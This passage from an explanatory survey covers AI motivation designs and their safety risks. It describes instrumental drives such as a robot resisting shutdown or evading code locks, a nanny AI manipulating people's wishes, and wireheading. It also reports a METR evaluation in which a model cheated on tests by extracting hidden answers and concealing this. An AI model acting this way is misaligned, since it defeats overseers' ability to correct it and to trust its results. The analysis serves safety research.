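For each goal *i*, *w* is its weight, the *C* terms are considerations in favour of the act, *p* is the number of these considerations, and the *D* terms are objections. All the terms in the examples below run from 0 to 1. The formula combines the considerations using a geometric mean, which a low value reduces more than it would an ordinary average. If an act scores 0.9 for comforting the student now and 0.4 for helping her tomorrow, the geometric mean is √0.36 = 0.6, while the ordinary average is 0.65. If either value were zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

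An objection of 1 makes its factor zero, so Mikeda and Goertzel expect strong objections to have "veto-like force", especially on grounds of legitimacy or safety. One test is to have CompanionAgent compare guided breathing with sending the student on a week of solitary silent meditation, starting tonight. The meditation might seem likely to bring deep relief, but it would be unsafe for someone in acute distress, so it gets the largest possible objection under legitimacy.

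| Goal (weight) | Guided breathing | Solitary retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Nurturing (0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Competence (0.3) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Legitimacy (0.2) | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The agent recommends the retreat. The objection cancels the legitimacy term, which was worth 0.16, and leaves the other two unchanged, because the formula applies the objections before adding up the goals. An objection can therefore lower an act's score by at most the weight of the goal it appears under.

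A designer could fix this by entering the same objection under every goal, which would make the whole score zero. The formula permits this, though Mikeda and Goertzel don't require it. Multiplying the total by the legitimacy factor would have the same effect. The designer could also raise the weight on legitimacy. In this example, any weight above 0.25 would be enough if the other two weights kept their proportions, but an act that scored higher on the other goals would need a higher weight.

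Even a score of zero would not be a complete veto, because the fast method's preferences also count. Suppose the fast method's weight, λ, is 0.89, and it assigns 0.8 to the retreat and 0.2 to breathing. If the slow method assigns zero to the retreat, the blended preference for the retreat is still 0.71, against 0.29 for breathing. The risk of illegitimacy should lower λ in such a case, but σ never reaches zero. A dependable veto would have to remove the act from the list before either method evaluates it.

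### How the governor limits change

At the end of each cycle, the agent has an old state *x* and a newly computed one, *x*\*. The governor blends them:

next state = (1 − α) · *x* + α · *x*\*

This α is different from the one in the formula for λ. It equals α₀(1 − individuation) + β₀ · transcendence, kept between 0 and 1. If α₀ is 0.3 and β₀ is 0.2, an agent with individuation at 0.8 and transcendence at 0.3 has an α of 0.12. When a cycle would raise arousal from 0.2 to 0.9, the governor limits the new value to 0.28. With individuation at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.9, α is 0.42 and arousal reaches 0.49.

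The governor slows change, but it does not by itself make the cycle contract. If the ungoverned cycle multiplies the gap between two states by 1.5, then with α fixed at 0.12 the governed cycle can still multiply it by 0.88 + 0.12 × 1.5 = 1.06. After forty cycles, the gap can be about ten times its original size. If the ungoverned cycle already contracts, with *c* = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the governor leaves the long-run bound at 0.25 and only slows the approach to it. The governor therefore gives people more time to notice a problem, but stability has to come from the rest of the design.

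Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between the scoring rule and the contraction condition. Doing so may be difficult, because a small change in the scores can switch the agent to a different act, after which it gets a different outcome and learns different lessons. The agent's full state also includes its models of the world, itself and the user, and the condition has no meaning for these models until someone defines a distance between them, for example between two models of the same student.

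### Unfinished work and the existing code

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their design as a synthesis with partial formalisation, not a complete implemented system. They have not settled on a final set of modulators, how the agent should generate candidate acts, or how to represent values and legitimacy. Some of the formulas also need tidying. For example, the urge equation subtracts a variable they call a deficit from its target, so the urge would weaken as the deficit grows. The equation works if the variable is the current level of the need.

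They also worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, so they keep its states, actions, confidence levels and governor open to inspection. This would help if the hidden objective had to work through the recorded variables, but less if it were inside a language model that proposes the candidate actions. The model could slant the list of candidates, and the logged choice from that list could still look reasonable.

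SingularityNET's *MetaMo Prototype* is an experimental controller for research assistants. It uses a commercial language model to rate each request for qualities such as urgency, complexity and ambiguity. An engine with goals, "anti-goals" and modulators then chooses among seven actions, including answering, asking for clarification and searching. The prototype only simulates the search and verification steps. A test program replays scripted conversations so that a developer can watch for oscillations or drift, but SingularityNET reports no results from it and no measurement of *c* or ε. A developer could estimate both by running two copies with slightly different starting states through the same conversations and recording the gap between their states after every turn.

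### Metagoals for an agent that rewrites itself

The contraction condition assumes a fixed *F*, but an AGI might replace *F* by rewriting its own code. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving such an agent a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. A metagoal can aim at *goal stability*, which keeps the top-level goals much the same, or at *moderated goal evolution*, which lets them change only gradually.

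Goertzel prefers this to four more familiar protections: making part of the code unchangeable, adding guardrails, appointing one AI as another's guardian, and having several AIs watch each other. In his view, the adaptable parts of a system will find ways around the fixed ones, and an AGI could persuade or bribe someone to change the supposedly unchangeable code. Guardians help only if their motives are good. He also considers human values too ambiguous and changeable to copy precisely into a machine. These are reasons to expect each protection to fail sometimes, but weaker reasons to leave the protections out. An agent that can work around a guardrail might also work around a metagoal. He hopes to prevent this by building the metagoal into the agent's whole way of thinking, but concedes that this is unlikely to give absolute guarantees.

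Goertzel represents the agent as a probability distribution over its possible states and self-modification as a rule that turns one distribution into the next. A *fixed point* is a distribution that the rule leaves unchanged. If the rule is a contraction with no allowance for error, then by the contraction mapping theorem there is exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying the rule converges to it from any starting distribution. For moderated evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which applies to a wider class of rules. It establishes that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it, so he turns to algorithms that search for a distribution the rule barely changes. He only sketches the proofs.

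Each kind of metagoal comes in three versions. The metagoal can stay constant, it can evolve gradually, or the agent can also gradually revise the metric it uses to measure change. The last version is the most flexible but the hardest to rely on, because an agent that revises its metric could come to count a large change as a small one.

Even if change is always measured the same way, limiting its rate doesn't limit the total. If each self-modification replaces 1% of the agent's current values, about half of its original values are gone after 69 modifications.

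### Goals that can repair themselves

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) returns to this slow drift and distinguishes three ways for an agent to have a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence expressing it exists in the system, *stable* if the agent's deliberate self-modifications don't drift away from it, and *possessed* if the agent would regenerate it after somebody deleted the sentence. A person's honesty is possessed in this sense because it is also present in her habits, memories and relationships.

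He measures how insecure a goal is with a number, where zero means that the agent fully possesses the goal. Self-modification and damage raise the number, and repair lowers it. The total drift stays under a ceiling if repair between changes always removes more than the next round of change and damage will add.

Suppose each round adds 0.1 to the dial and repair then halves the reading. The first three peaks are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and no later peak exceeds 0.2. This is the earlier bound with ε = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.05 each time, the peaks rise by 0.05 per round and the dial reaches 1 at the nineteenth change, even though each change still adds only 0.1.

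For Hyperon, Goertzel proposes storing each core value together with the memories that support it and the links through which it affects decisions. Explicit rules would rebuild whichever of these went missing. He also proposes a repeatable test in which researchers copy the agent into a sandbox, delete a goal or some of its supporting memories, and time the recovery. He believes that OmegaClaw, a simplified Hyperon agent, can already possess goals, but the experiments that would measure this have not yet been run.

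He points out that an adversary could attack such an agent without touching its goals by starving the repair process of computing resources, for which it competes with the agent's other processes. He recommends guaranteeing repair a minimum share. That share would also protect a goal that the designer got wrong. If the owner deleted the goal, the repair rules would rebuild it from the surviving memories, unless they could distinguish her correction from damage.

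## Loosemore's case for motivation spread over many weak constraints

An agent's goals can be stable, as MetaMo tries to make them, and still be wrong. Several AI researchers argue that even a small mistake in a very capable machine's goals could be disastrous. In his reply, Richard Loosemore says he thinks this danger is confined to one kind of machine, which will never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He proposes spreading an agent's motivation over a very large number of weak constraints, so that no single statement decides what the agent does.

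### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

One of the arguments Loosemore attacks comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a ten-minute version in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where the example is a robot built only to play chess. The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
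2. One possible action is to change itself. A faster algorithm would help for the rest of the robot's existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. If programmers lock its code, it can look for a way round the lock, such as building a second machine to do the forbidden computations.
3. A careless change could damage its goals, so the robot first has to work out exactly what they are.
4. It will remove inconsistencies from its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as an expected-utility maximiser.
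5. It will protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would stop pursuing its present goals.
6. It will protect itself, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
7. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but they are instrumental subgoals, because nobody builds them in and the robot has them only because they help it play chess. This makes them harder to remove than a need in Psi. A designer can delete the need for water from a Psi agent's list of needs, but the chess robot has no separate entry for staying switched on.

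Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and its owner reaches for the switch. If resisting has a 50% chance of working, the robot can expect 500 more wins by resisting and none by giving in. Even a 1% chance gives it an expected ten wins. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following this step.

The other subgoals work similarly. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors. It may also copy itself, but each copy will still usually want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

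### How far the premises reach

The theorem in step 4 requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are. A robot could consistently prefer obeying the off switch to winning any number of games. Omohundro allows for this, since he expects ruthless pursuit of resources only "without explicit goals to the contrary". Researchers also disagree about whether the need for consistency pushes advanced AI towards pursuing goals at all. Rohin Shah has argued against this idea, and AI Impacts defends it against him.

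Homeostatic needs weaken step 7 more than step 6. A household robot whose need for charge is met at 80 points has no use for a power station. But the need will return tomorrow, so a robot that plans that far ahead still has a reason to be switched on then.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. More computing power would make such a program better at choosing between a bishop and a knight, but would not lead it to consider its plug. This argument holds for a program that considers only chess moves, but it is less reassuring for a household robot, whose planner has to consider plugs, doors and people.

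### Code that does what it says

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a different route to disaster, in which a machine executes its motivation code correctly but the programmers have misunderstood what the code means. In his example, programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and build a powerful AI to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The AI might work well during development but later fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy would be clever enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

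Loosemore (2014) sides with Hibbard in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to the psychologist Gary Marcus's suggestion that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it odd to call such a machine superintelligent, since most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same plan.

### Logical machines and swarms

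Loosemore argues that these scenarios all assume what he calls a *Canonical Logical AI*. Each of its basic elements stands for something in the world, has a clear meaning, and contains no hidden mechanisms. The AI combines these elements into statements with a degree of truth. It stores its goals as statements too, breaks them into subgoals, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Loosemore traces this design back to the goal-planning programs of Newell and Simon. Soar belongs to the same tradition, although a Soar agent does not have to calculate expected utility.

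He calls his alternative *swarm relaxation*. Its elements may have no clear meaning individually, and much of the system's behaviour depends on how they interact. Many weak constraints connect them, each making some combinations of states more likely without forcing any. The elements keep adjusting to one another until the system settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as it can. The motivational system works the same way, so what the agent wants depends on a great deal of context.

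Loosemore gave no equations and tested no such system. In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he acknowledges that nobody has built an AGI this way, although neural networks use some of the same ideas.

### The nanny under both designs

Suppose a logical nanny's goal is to maximise happiness, which its programmers defined as a score from 0 to 10 based on brain chemistry. Ordinary help, such as finding people doctors and friends, reliably brings the score to 6. The drip has a 95% chance of bringing it to 10 and a 5% chance of bringing it to 0, so its expected utility is 9.5.

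The nanny announces its plan and everyone protests. It believes them and concludes that they will resist, which lowers the drip's chance of success to 80%. The plan is now worth 8, still more than 6, because the protests cannot change what the nanny counts as happiness.

A swarm nanny would also give some weight to brain chemistry. A simple model of its choice adds the weights of the constraints a plan satisfies and subtracts the weights of those it violates. Suppose pleasure has a weight of 20, and ordinary help satisfies it halfway, for 10 points. Another 60 constraints have a weight of 1 each. Some of these are things the nanny has learned about happiness, such as that people usually refuse what makes them miserable, like to see their friends, and tend to be hurt by force.

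| Plan | Pleasure | Other constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | +10 | 40 satisfied, 20 violated: +20 | 30 |
| Drip, against people's wishes | +20 | 60 violated: −60 | −40 |
| Drip, after changing people's minds | +20 | 40 satisfied, 20 violated: +20 | 40 |

In the second row, the swarm nanny rejects the drip by a wide margin, even though pleasure is by far its heaviest constraint. The strength of Loosemore's design is that one badly defined goal cannot decide the outcome when dozens of other considerations count against it.

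The third row shows how the design could fail if many of the constraints depend on the same thing. In this case, 40 of them depend on what people say they want, and the nanny has found a way to make people say they want the drip. Those 40 constraints now favour the plan, which beats ordinary help by 10 points.

A designer could give extra weight to the constraint against tampering with people's minds. In this example, a weight above 6 would be enough if ordinary help satisfies that constraint. But the more constraints the nanny can switch by tampering, the more weight this one needs, until people's safety again depends on a single constraint that the designer must get right.

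### The charge of infallibility

Loosemore's main charge is that the logical nanny must follow a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which means that once it has reached a conclusion, no evidence can persuade it that its reasoning went wrong. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its knowledge can become outdated, its probabilities may be wrong, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. It would also know that its makers might still need to improve its reasoning. Loosemore concludes that a superintelligence could not tolerate the contradiction between knowing all this and acting as if it were infallible.

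The example works without this doctrine, because the nanny lowered its estimate from 95% to 80% when people protested. Even if it lowered the estimate further, perhaps to 70%, to allow for faulty reasoning, the drip would still score higher, by 7 to 6. The doctrine would explain why a machine ignored evidence about its plan's consequences, but the nanny considers that evidence and still has the wrong goal.

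An explicit utility calculation can also account for protests if the designers make the goal uncertain. Suppose the nanny's goal is to produce whatever its makers meant by happiness. After the protests, it estimates a 30% chance that they meant brain chemistry and a 70% chance that they meant a life people would choose for themselves. On the first reading, help is worth 6 and the drip 10. On the second, help is worth 7 and the drip −50. Even if the drip is certain to work, its expected utility is 3 − 35 = −32, compared with 1.8 + 4.9 = 6.7 for help. The nanny therefore rejects the drip, even though it fits Loosemore's definition of a Canonical Logical AI.

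So the content of the goal matters at least as much as the architecture. The designers of this nanny would still have to specify what counts as evidence of their intentions, and a mistake there could bring back the original problem.

### Knowing without caring

Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's answer to critics like Hibbard, who imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and may "reinterpret the code to do the right thing if the programmer made a mistake". Yudkowsky holds that there is no such ghost, because whatever checks the code is also code. A machine can understand what its programmers meant without having any motive to do it. MIRI's supporters often summarise this by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care.

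An online critique, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, applies this to the nanny. The nanny would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because they programmed it to make people happy, not to do what programmers want. A reader of Loosemore's longer version calls benevolence as the programmers coded it B001 and benevolence as they meant it B002. A machine built to maximise B001 has no reason to switch to B002 when it discovers the difference.

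People have a similar relationship to evolution. Someone can know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and still use contraception without feeling any contradiction.

Loosemore replied that this merely repeats the claim he had refuted. He defines the doctrine as a machine's sticking to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the resulting plan conflicts with the goal's purpose. He also reports that when he presented the paper, Omohundro readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the machines he had described. But this definition describes what the machine does and does not show that it holds contradictory beliefs, since it can be true both that its makers meant B002 and that it is maximising B001.

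Loosemore's better reply is about how the machine would have developed. He concedes that some planning mechanisms would produce the nanny's behaviour, but expects a machine with one to make absurd mistakes everywhere, and so never to learn enough to outwit anyone. This is plausible for mistakes about facts. If the nanny misunderstood ovens, it would burn the dinner, and either it or its programmers would correct the error. But if it mistakenly defined happiness as a state of brain chemistry, the error might cause no trouble for years, because until the nanny has a dopamine drip, the best way to improve people's brain chemistry may be to find them doctors and friends.

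Loosemore also predicts that a logical AGI would notice the flaw in its design and turn itself into a swarm. If its reasoning were unreliable, it would have a motive to repair that reasoning. But it would judge any new design by its present goal, and it would expect a swarm that rejected the dopamine drip to produce less happiness. Omohundro's fifth step gives it a reason to keep the goal and repair only the reasoning.

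### Asking the programmers first

In addition to relying on the machine's good sense, Loosemore proposes *checking code* that would compare the machine's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky considers this an extremely good idea but sees how it could fail. If the machine's goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, it might do this most fully by rewiring their brains.

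Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire people's brains without first asking their permission. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive, when a designer could easily rank it lower. This is a good answer to the scenario as Yudkowsky states it, because a rule to get permission before acting is different from a goal of getting as much approval as possible, and a designer can put the rule first.

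Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a wish-granting device with a button for its user to press if he regrets the result. The device makes presses extremely unlikely, so a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button. Loosemore's rule avoids this particular problem because it requires approval in advance, whereas the device can proceed as long as the user doesn't press the button.

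However, the rule still has to specify which actions need permission. The nanny would be useless if it had to ask before every sentence, but if it may talk freely, it can gradually persuade the programmers to accept the drip without any single remark looking like tampering. The designer would have to define the difference between informing and manipulating people, which may be about as hard as defining happiness.

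A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, proposes building AI that follows instructions safely, and argues that the most important motives for this are those that make it reject opportunities to go rogue. An AI nanny with a crude idea of happiness could then be safe if it reliably refused to use force or deception. This reduces how much the designer has to get right about what people value, but leaves less room for error about what the machine must refuse to do.

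### Seven billion examples

Loosemore counts about seven billion human-level swarm relaxation systems, because he regards every human being as one, and no human-level Canonical Logical AIs, because nobody has turned a logic-based program into an AGI.

If human brains work largely by weak constraints, humans are good evidence that such a design can produce general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. People with mixed motives often restrain themselves, but others with the same kind of brain have started wars and run death camps. The constraints that stop most people from hurting others depend partly on inherited social feelings and upbringing, and a machine could work by weak constraints without having either.

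Counting seven billion people also exaggerates the evidence, since they are variations on one evolved design rather than separate tests. Nearly all of them have lived among others of similar strength who could stop them. A superintelligent nanny would not have that check, and the record of the few people who came closest to escaping it, such as absolute rulers, is discouraging. People also protect themselves and gather resources, which fits Omohundro's last two steps quite well.

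### Cheating in a recent evaluation

Today's language models offer a partial test unavailable to Loosemore in 2014. They store what they have learned across billions of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning individually. Although they are not swarm relaxation systems, in that respect they are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded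 those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The result favours Yudkowsky's side on one important point, because it shows that a system can be good at long, difficult tasks and still pursue a high score in ways its testers had ruled out. Loosemore expected this kind of failure to keep a machine incompetent. The cheating also weakens the objection about chess programs, because the model could act on the test environment as well as on the problem it was given.

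METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol do not settle the larger dispute. METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, but did not establish that the model understood what the testers wanted each time it cheated. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The tests focused on capability, and cheating on a software task is not evidence that a model wants to survive or gain resources. Loosemore could also reply that nobody gave GPT-5.6 Sol the motivational system he proposed, so its behaviour is evidence against the idea that diffuse knowledge is enough for safety, but does not test his own design.

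## How goals change in an agent modelled on the brain

Loosemore points to people as evidence that an agent with diffuse motives can be safe. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) consider a *neuromorphic* machine, which would resemble people more closely because its developers would copy the essential computations of the human brain. They later described several ways in which an intelligent agent's goals could change as it learns.

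### Reasoning about a machine as if it were a person

Although it is usually a mistake to explain a machine's behaviour by human motives, Jilk and colleagues argue that doing so is appropriate, and even crucial, for neuromorphic AGI, because the machine would share some of the mechanisms that produce human behaviour. For example, if a robot had a copy of the circuits that make hungry people irritable, its owner could reasonably expect it to be irritable when its battery ran low.

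The strength of the analogy depends on what the developers copy. A robot that learns in a human-like way but lacks the circuits behind sympathy might pick up a language as a child does and still not care about anyone.

Jilk and colleagues also suggest that basic drives towards social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities and may help to make the machine friendly to people. A robot that sought company would hear more speech and watch more people at work, so it would learn faster, and it would also have a reason to care how people responded to it. If this is right, developers would have less need to choose between a capable machine and a safe one. But the suggestion is untested, and a robot that wanted company without caring about people's welfare could try to stop its owner from leaving home.

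*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that expectations about the safety of any AGI should draw much more on animals and humans, the only existing examples of general intelligence. This is harder to defend than the 2017 argument, because today's most successful AI systems are based on statistics and decision theory rather than biology.

### How the brain holds a goal

In an opinion article from 2020, O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, describes a goal as a pattern of activity spread over several areas at the front of the brain. It has at least three components. For a thirsty person on a sofa, they would be roughly as follows:

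- *The outcome.* The orbitofrontal cortex keeps track of the water she wants. Older areas deep in the brain, such as the hypothalamus, tie this part of the goal to bodily and social needs.
- *The plan.* The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the plan of walking to the kitchen and filling a glass.
- *The utility.* The anterior cingulate cortex weighs the value of the water against the effort of getting up.

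These areas influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits well overall. O'Reilly calls this constraint satisfaction, and it resembles the process Loosemore proposed. O'Reilly's group has built it into working models, including a simulated rat called Emery. Emery's maze has four places, which offer meat, water, sugar and vegetables. On each run, the rat lacks two things, such as water and vitamins. What it finds at any of the places may also be bad, such as rotten meat or bitter vegetables. The outcome, plan and utility areas of its model brain settle together on one target, which the rat keeps as it approaches.

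The brain evaluates one plan at a time. If it considered two at once and the cingulate cortex signalled "too much effort", it could not tell which plan the signal was about. The basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, then approve or reject the plan based on past learning. If they reject it, the brain tries another. Simon also concluded that goals need serial processing, and O'Reilly adds that serial processing makes the brain more flexible by letting it reuse the same machinery for each new problem.

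An overseer could not read such a goal from a single place. In monkeys, individual neurons in all these areas respond to all three components, and the differences between areas are clear only across whole populations of neurons.

People also value a goal differently before and after they commit to it. O'Reilly describes a cautious phase of choosing, which explains why people put off their taxes, and an engaged phase, in which they focus narrowly on the goal and may neglect other needs and find it unpleasant to give up. A robot with both phases might sincerely agree, before it starts mopping, to stop whenever its owner asks, and then resist when it has only one corner left.

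O'Reilly does not explain how people acquire entirely new goals. Many models, including Emery's, start with a fixed list of goals, but a person can come to want almost anything.

### Motivation drift

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues suggest that new goals arise by association. Something that reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, and people start to pursue it for its own sake, as they do with money. This process is also one source of motivation drift, in which learning changes what an agent values.

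Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 10 whenever its owner thanks it for tea. The kettle always boils first, so the robot learns to value a boiling kettle too. That value starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards 10 each time, reaching 2 after one pot of tea, 3.6 after two and about 8.9 after ten. If the owner then gives up tea, the learned value still gives the robot a reason to boil the kettle.

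How much this matters depends on how long the acquired value lasts. Under the simplest learning rules, it fades once the reward stops, and ten unrewarded boilings at the same rate would bring the kettle's value back down to about 1. Human values can last much longer. Herd and colleagues point out that people collect stamps and redecorate their homes while their neighbours go hungry. The researchers would not want a machine's goals to change that unpredictably.

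The obvious remedy is to fix the robot's goals in advance. Each time it considered boiling water, it would work out whether that would lead to something on its fixed list of goals, and it would never value the kettle itself.

### Representation drift

A fixed goal can still lead to new behaviour, because a learning agent keeps revising its concepts, a process called representation drift. In one of Herd and colleagues' examples, a person decides that cows are pets, so the unchanged rule "protect pets" now applies to cows on a dairy farm. They also discuss a machine built to maximise diamonds, an example from a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu. The machine's designers might define a diamond by how carbon atoms are bonded, but the machine could misapply this definition once it learned about quarks.

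Human happiness is much harder to define than a diamond. As a machine learned more about happiness, it might move from ordinary ways of pleasing people to forcing heroin on them, like the nanny with its dopamine drip. Goertzel's metagoals, which limit how an agent may rewrite its goals, would not necessarily prevent this, because the machine would not have rewritten its goals.

A rule like Loosemore's, that the machine must check with people first, only partly helps because the machine's understanding of the rule can also drift. Herd and colleagues see some promise in having a machine take directions from a carefully defined person or group. But a flaw in the definition could again lead to misinterpretation, and outsiders could exploit a rigid definition. For example, if the robot obeyed whoever held its owner's phone, a thief could control the robot by stealing the phone.

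Letting value spread by association gives an agent's goals some protection when its beliefs change. Herd and colleagues use another of Pärnpuu's examples, a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it and later loses his faith. If he worked out the value of charity afresh each time, it would drop to zero once he stopped believing. In practice, many people in his position go on helping and find a new justification, because charity has acquired a value of its own. The persistence that makes a robot go on boiling an unwanted kettle can therefore also keep it kind when its beliefs change.

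An agent might also protect its own goals, as Omohundro expects. In *The alignment stability problem*, Herd thinks this works well if the agent's values form one coherent construct, but he is less confident about an agent that must balance many goals and keeps learning after its release. Such an agent may also reinterpret its goals deliberately. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical well-meaning assistant, built on a language model, that thinks carefully about what its goals mean in order to achieve them better. The assistant might reach a conclusion its makers dislike, even though it started with good intentions.

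### Motivation hacking

Wireheading takes its name from a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven, in which people stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains with electricity. Herd and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In *motivation hacking*, the agent edits the system that assigns value. In *representation hacking*, it instead changes its picture of the world.

A wireheaded robot would have a reason to keep itself running, even if it did nothing useful. Herd and colleagues argue that a superintelligent one could threaten humanity, because the only certain way to prevent people from interfering would be to eliminate them.

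In one thought experiment, a person is offered an implant that produces permanent ecstasy, has no side effects, and switches off long enough each day for her to eat. She would accept it if she wanted to maximize her total future reward. If she judged the offer by her current goals, such as raising her children well, she would refuse, because she would stop caring about those goals and so would not achieve them.

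The two ways of judging a plan can be written as

future reward = Σ γᵗ · *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ)

current goals = Σ γᵗ · *R*₀(*s*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world on day *t*, *R*ₜ is the motivational system the agent will have on that day, *R*₀ is the one it has now, and γ makes distant days count for less. The two sums differ only in which version of the agent assigns the value.

Let γ be 0.9, so that a constant daily value adds up to ten times that amount. The household robot gives a clean house a value of 5 a day and a dirty one 0. If it keeps cleaning, both sums come to 50. If it hacks itself to register 100 a day and lets the house get dirty, the first sum is 1,000 and the second is 0. A robot that uses the first sum will hack itself, while one that uses the second will keep cleaning, even though it can predict exactly how pleasant the hack would be.

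This defence requires *model-based* evaluation, in which the agent predicts an action's effect on the world and then judges the predicted result. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that reinforcement learners could also judge plans this way. Herd and colleagues find the reasoning valid in the abstract but not entirely compelling, partly because of the resources it would require.

### The cost of judging every plan

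The alternative is *model-free* evaluation, in which the agent relies on how well similar situations turned out in the past, without predicting any particular result. This takes much less computation. If the robot has ten options at each of six steps, it has a million sequences to compare. If it uses learned hunches to discard all but the best three at each step, only 729 remain. People seem to use model-based reasoning for only some of their decisions and may use hunches to narrow down the rest.

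An intelligent agent also has to choose what to think about. Herd and colleagues doubt that it could practically make a full prediction for every line of thought, and they expect that an agent that tried this would fall behind one that relied on hunches. They suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses its thoughts by hunch but fully evaluates its actions, especially those as serious as editing its own motives.

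The compromise protects the agent only if the agent rates the hack poorly by its current values. People can value abstract ideas, such as "a new source of pleasure", because new pleasures have been rewarding before. Someone who has never seen a wireheading machine may therefore find a future with one attractive, even when she judges it by her present values. If the household robot had learned to value such a future at 8 a day, the hack would score 80 by its current goals and cleaning would score 50, so the hack would come out ahead under full evaluation.

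Hunches also affect which actions the agent evaluates. If thinking about careful plans has usually been frustrating, the agent may drop them early and compare only the plans that were pleasant to think about. This is an inference from the design, and Herd and colleagues do not test it.

### Representation hacking

As one example, Herd and colleagues describe an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them because real ones need food and somewhere to live. They consider the popularity of video games weak evidence that people are drawn to something similar.

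Judging plans by current goals does not prevent this if a simulated bunny counts as a bunny. The designer would also have to define each goal so that no simulation could satisfy it. Association makes the problem worse because it spreads value to whatever resembles the original, and a simulation can resemble it very closely.

Everitt and his co-workers proposed a different rule, which Herd and colleagues describe as forbidding any action that the agent expects to shift its model of the world. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the kitchen floor is clean. If it looks, there is a 40% chance that it will become certain the floor is clean and a 60% chance that it will become certain the floor is dirty. Its average belief afterwards is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, the same as before, so the rule allows it to look. The rule forbids the robot to tape a photograph of a clean floor over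 its camera if it would then believe what it sees, because its belief would rise to 100% whether or not the floor is clean.

Mopping also makes the robot more confident that the floor is clean, so a practical version would have to distinguish changes to the floor from changes to the evidence. Herd and colleagues think such rules might work but worry that their complexity would add risks.

### Why each remedy worsens another risk

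Herd and colleagues' main result is that a designer cannot remove all four risks with the same choice.

| Risk | Fixed goals | Value that spreads by association |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Prevented | Likely |
| Representation drift | Potentially catastrophic | Much reduced |
| Motivation hacking | Reduced, if the agent judges plans by its current goals | Likely, especially with model-free evaluation |
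| Representation hacking | Reduced, if simulations cannot satisfy the goals | Hard to avoid |

Fixed goals do better in three of the four rows, but this count is misleading because the two entries on hacking depend on resource-intensive evaluation and careful definitions. Nobody yet knows how to write such definitions for a goal like human happiness, and a designer who had them would also have solved much of the problem of representation drift.

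Herd and colleagues do not choose between the two designs, but they find the human-like one attractive, partly because the brain is the only working model of general intelligence and a fixed-goal machine might be too difficult to build in time. An intermediate design is also possible, such as a robot with a fixed concern for its owner's safety that learns all its other preferences. It could still misinterpret "safety", but its other values might keep its behaviour reasonable if it did.

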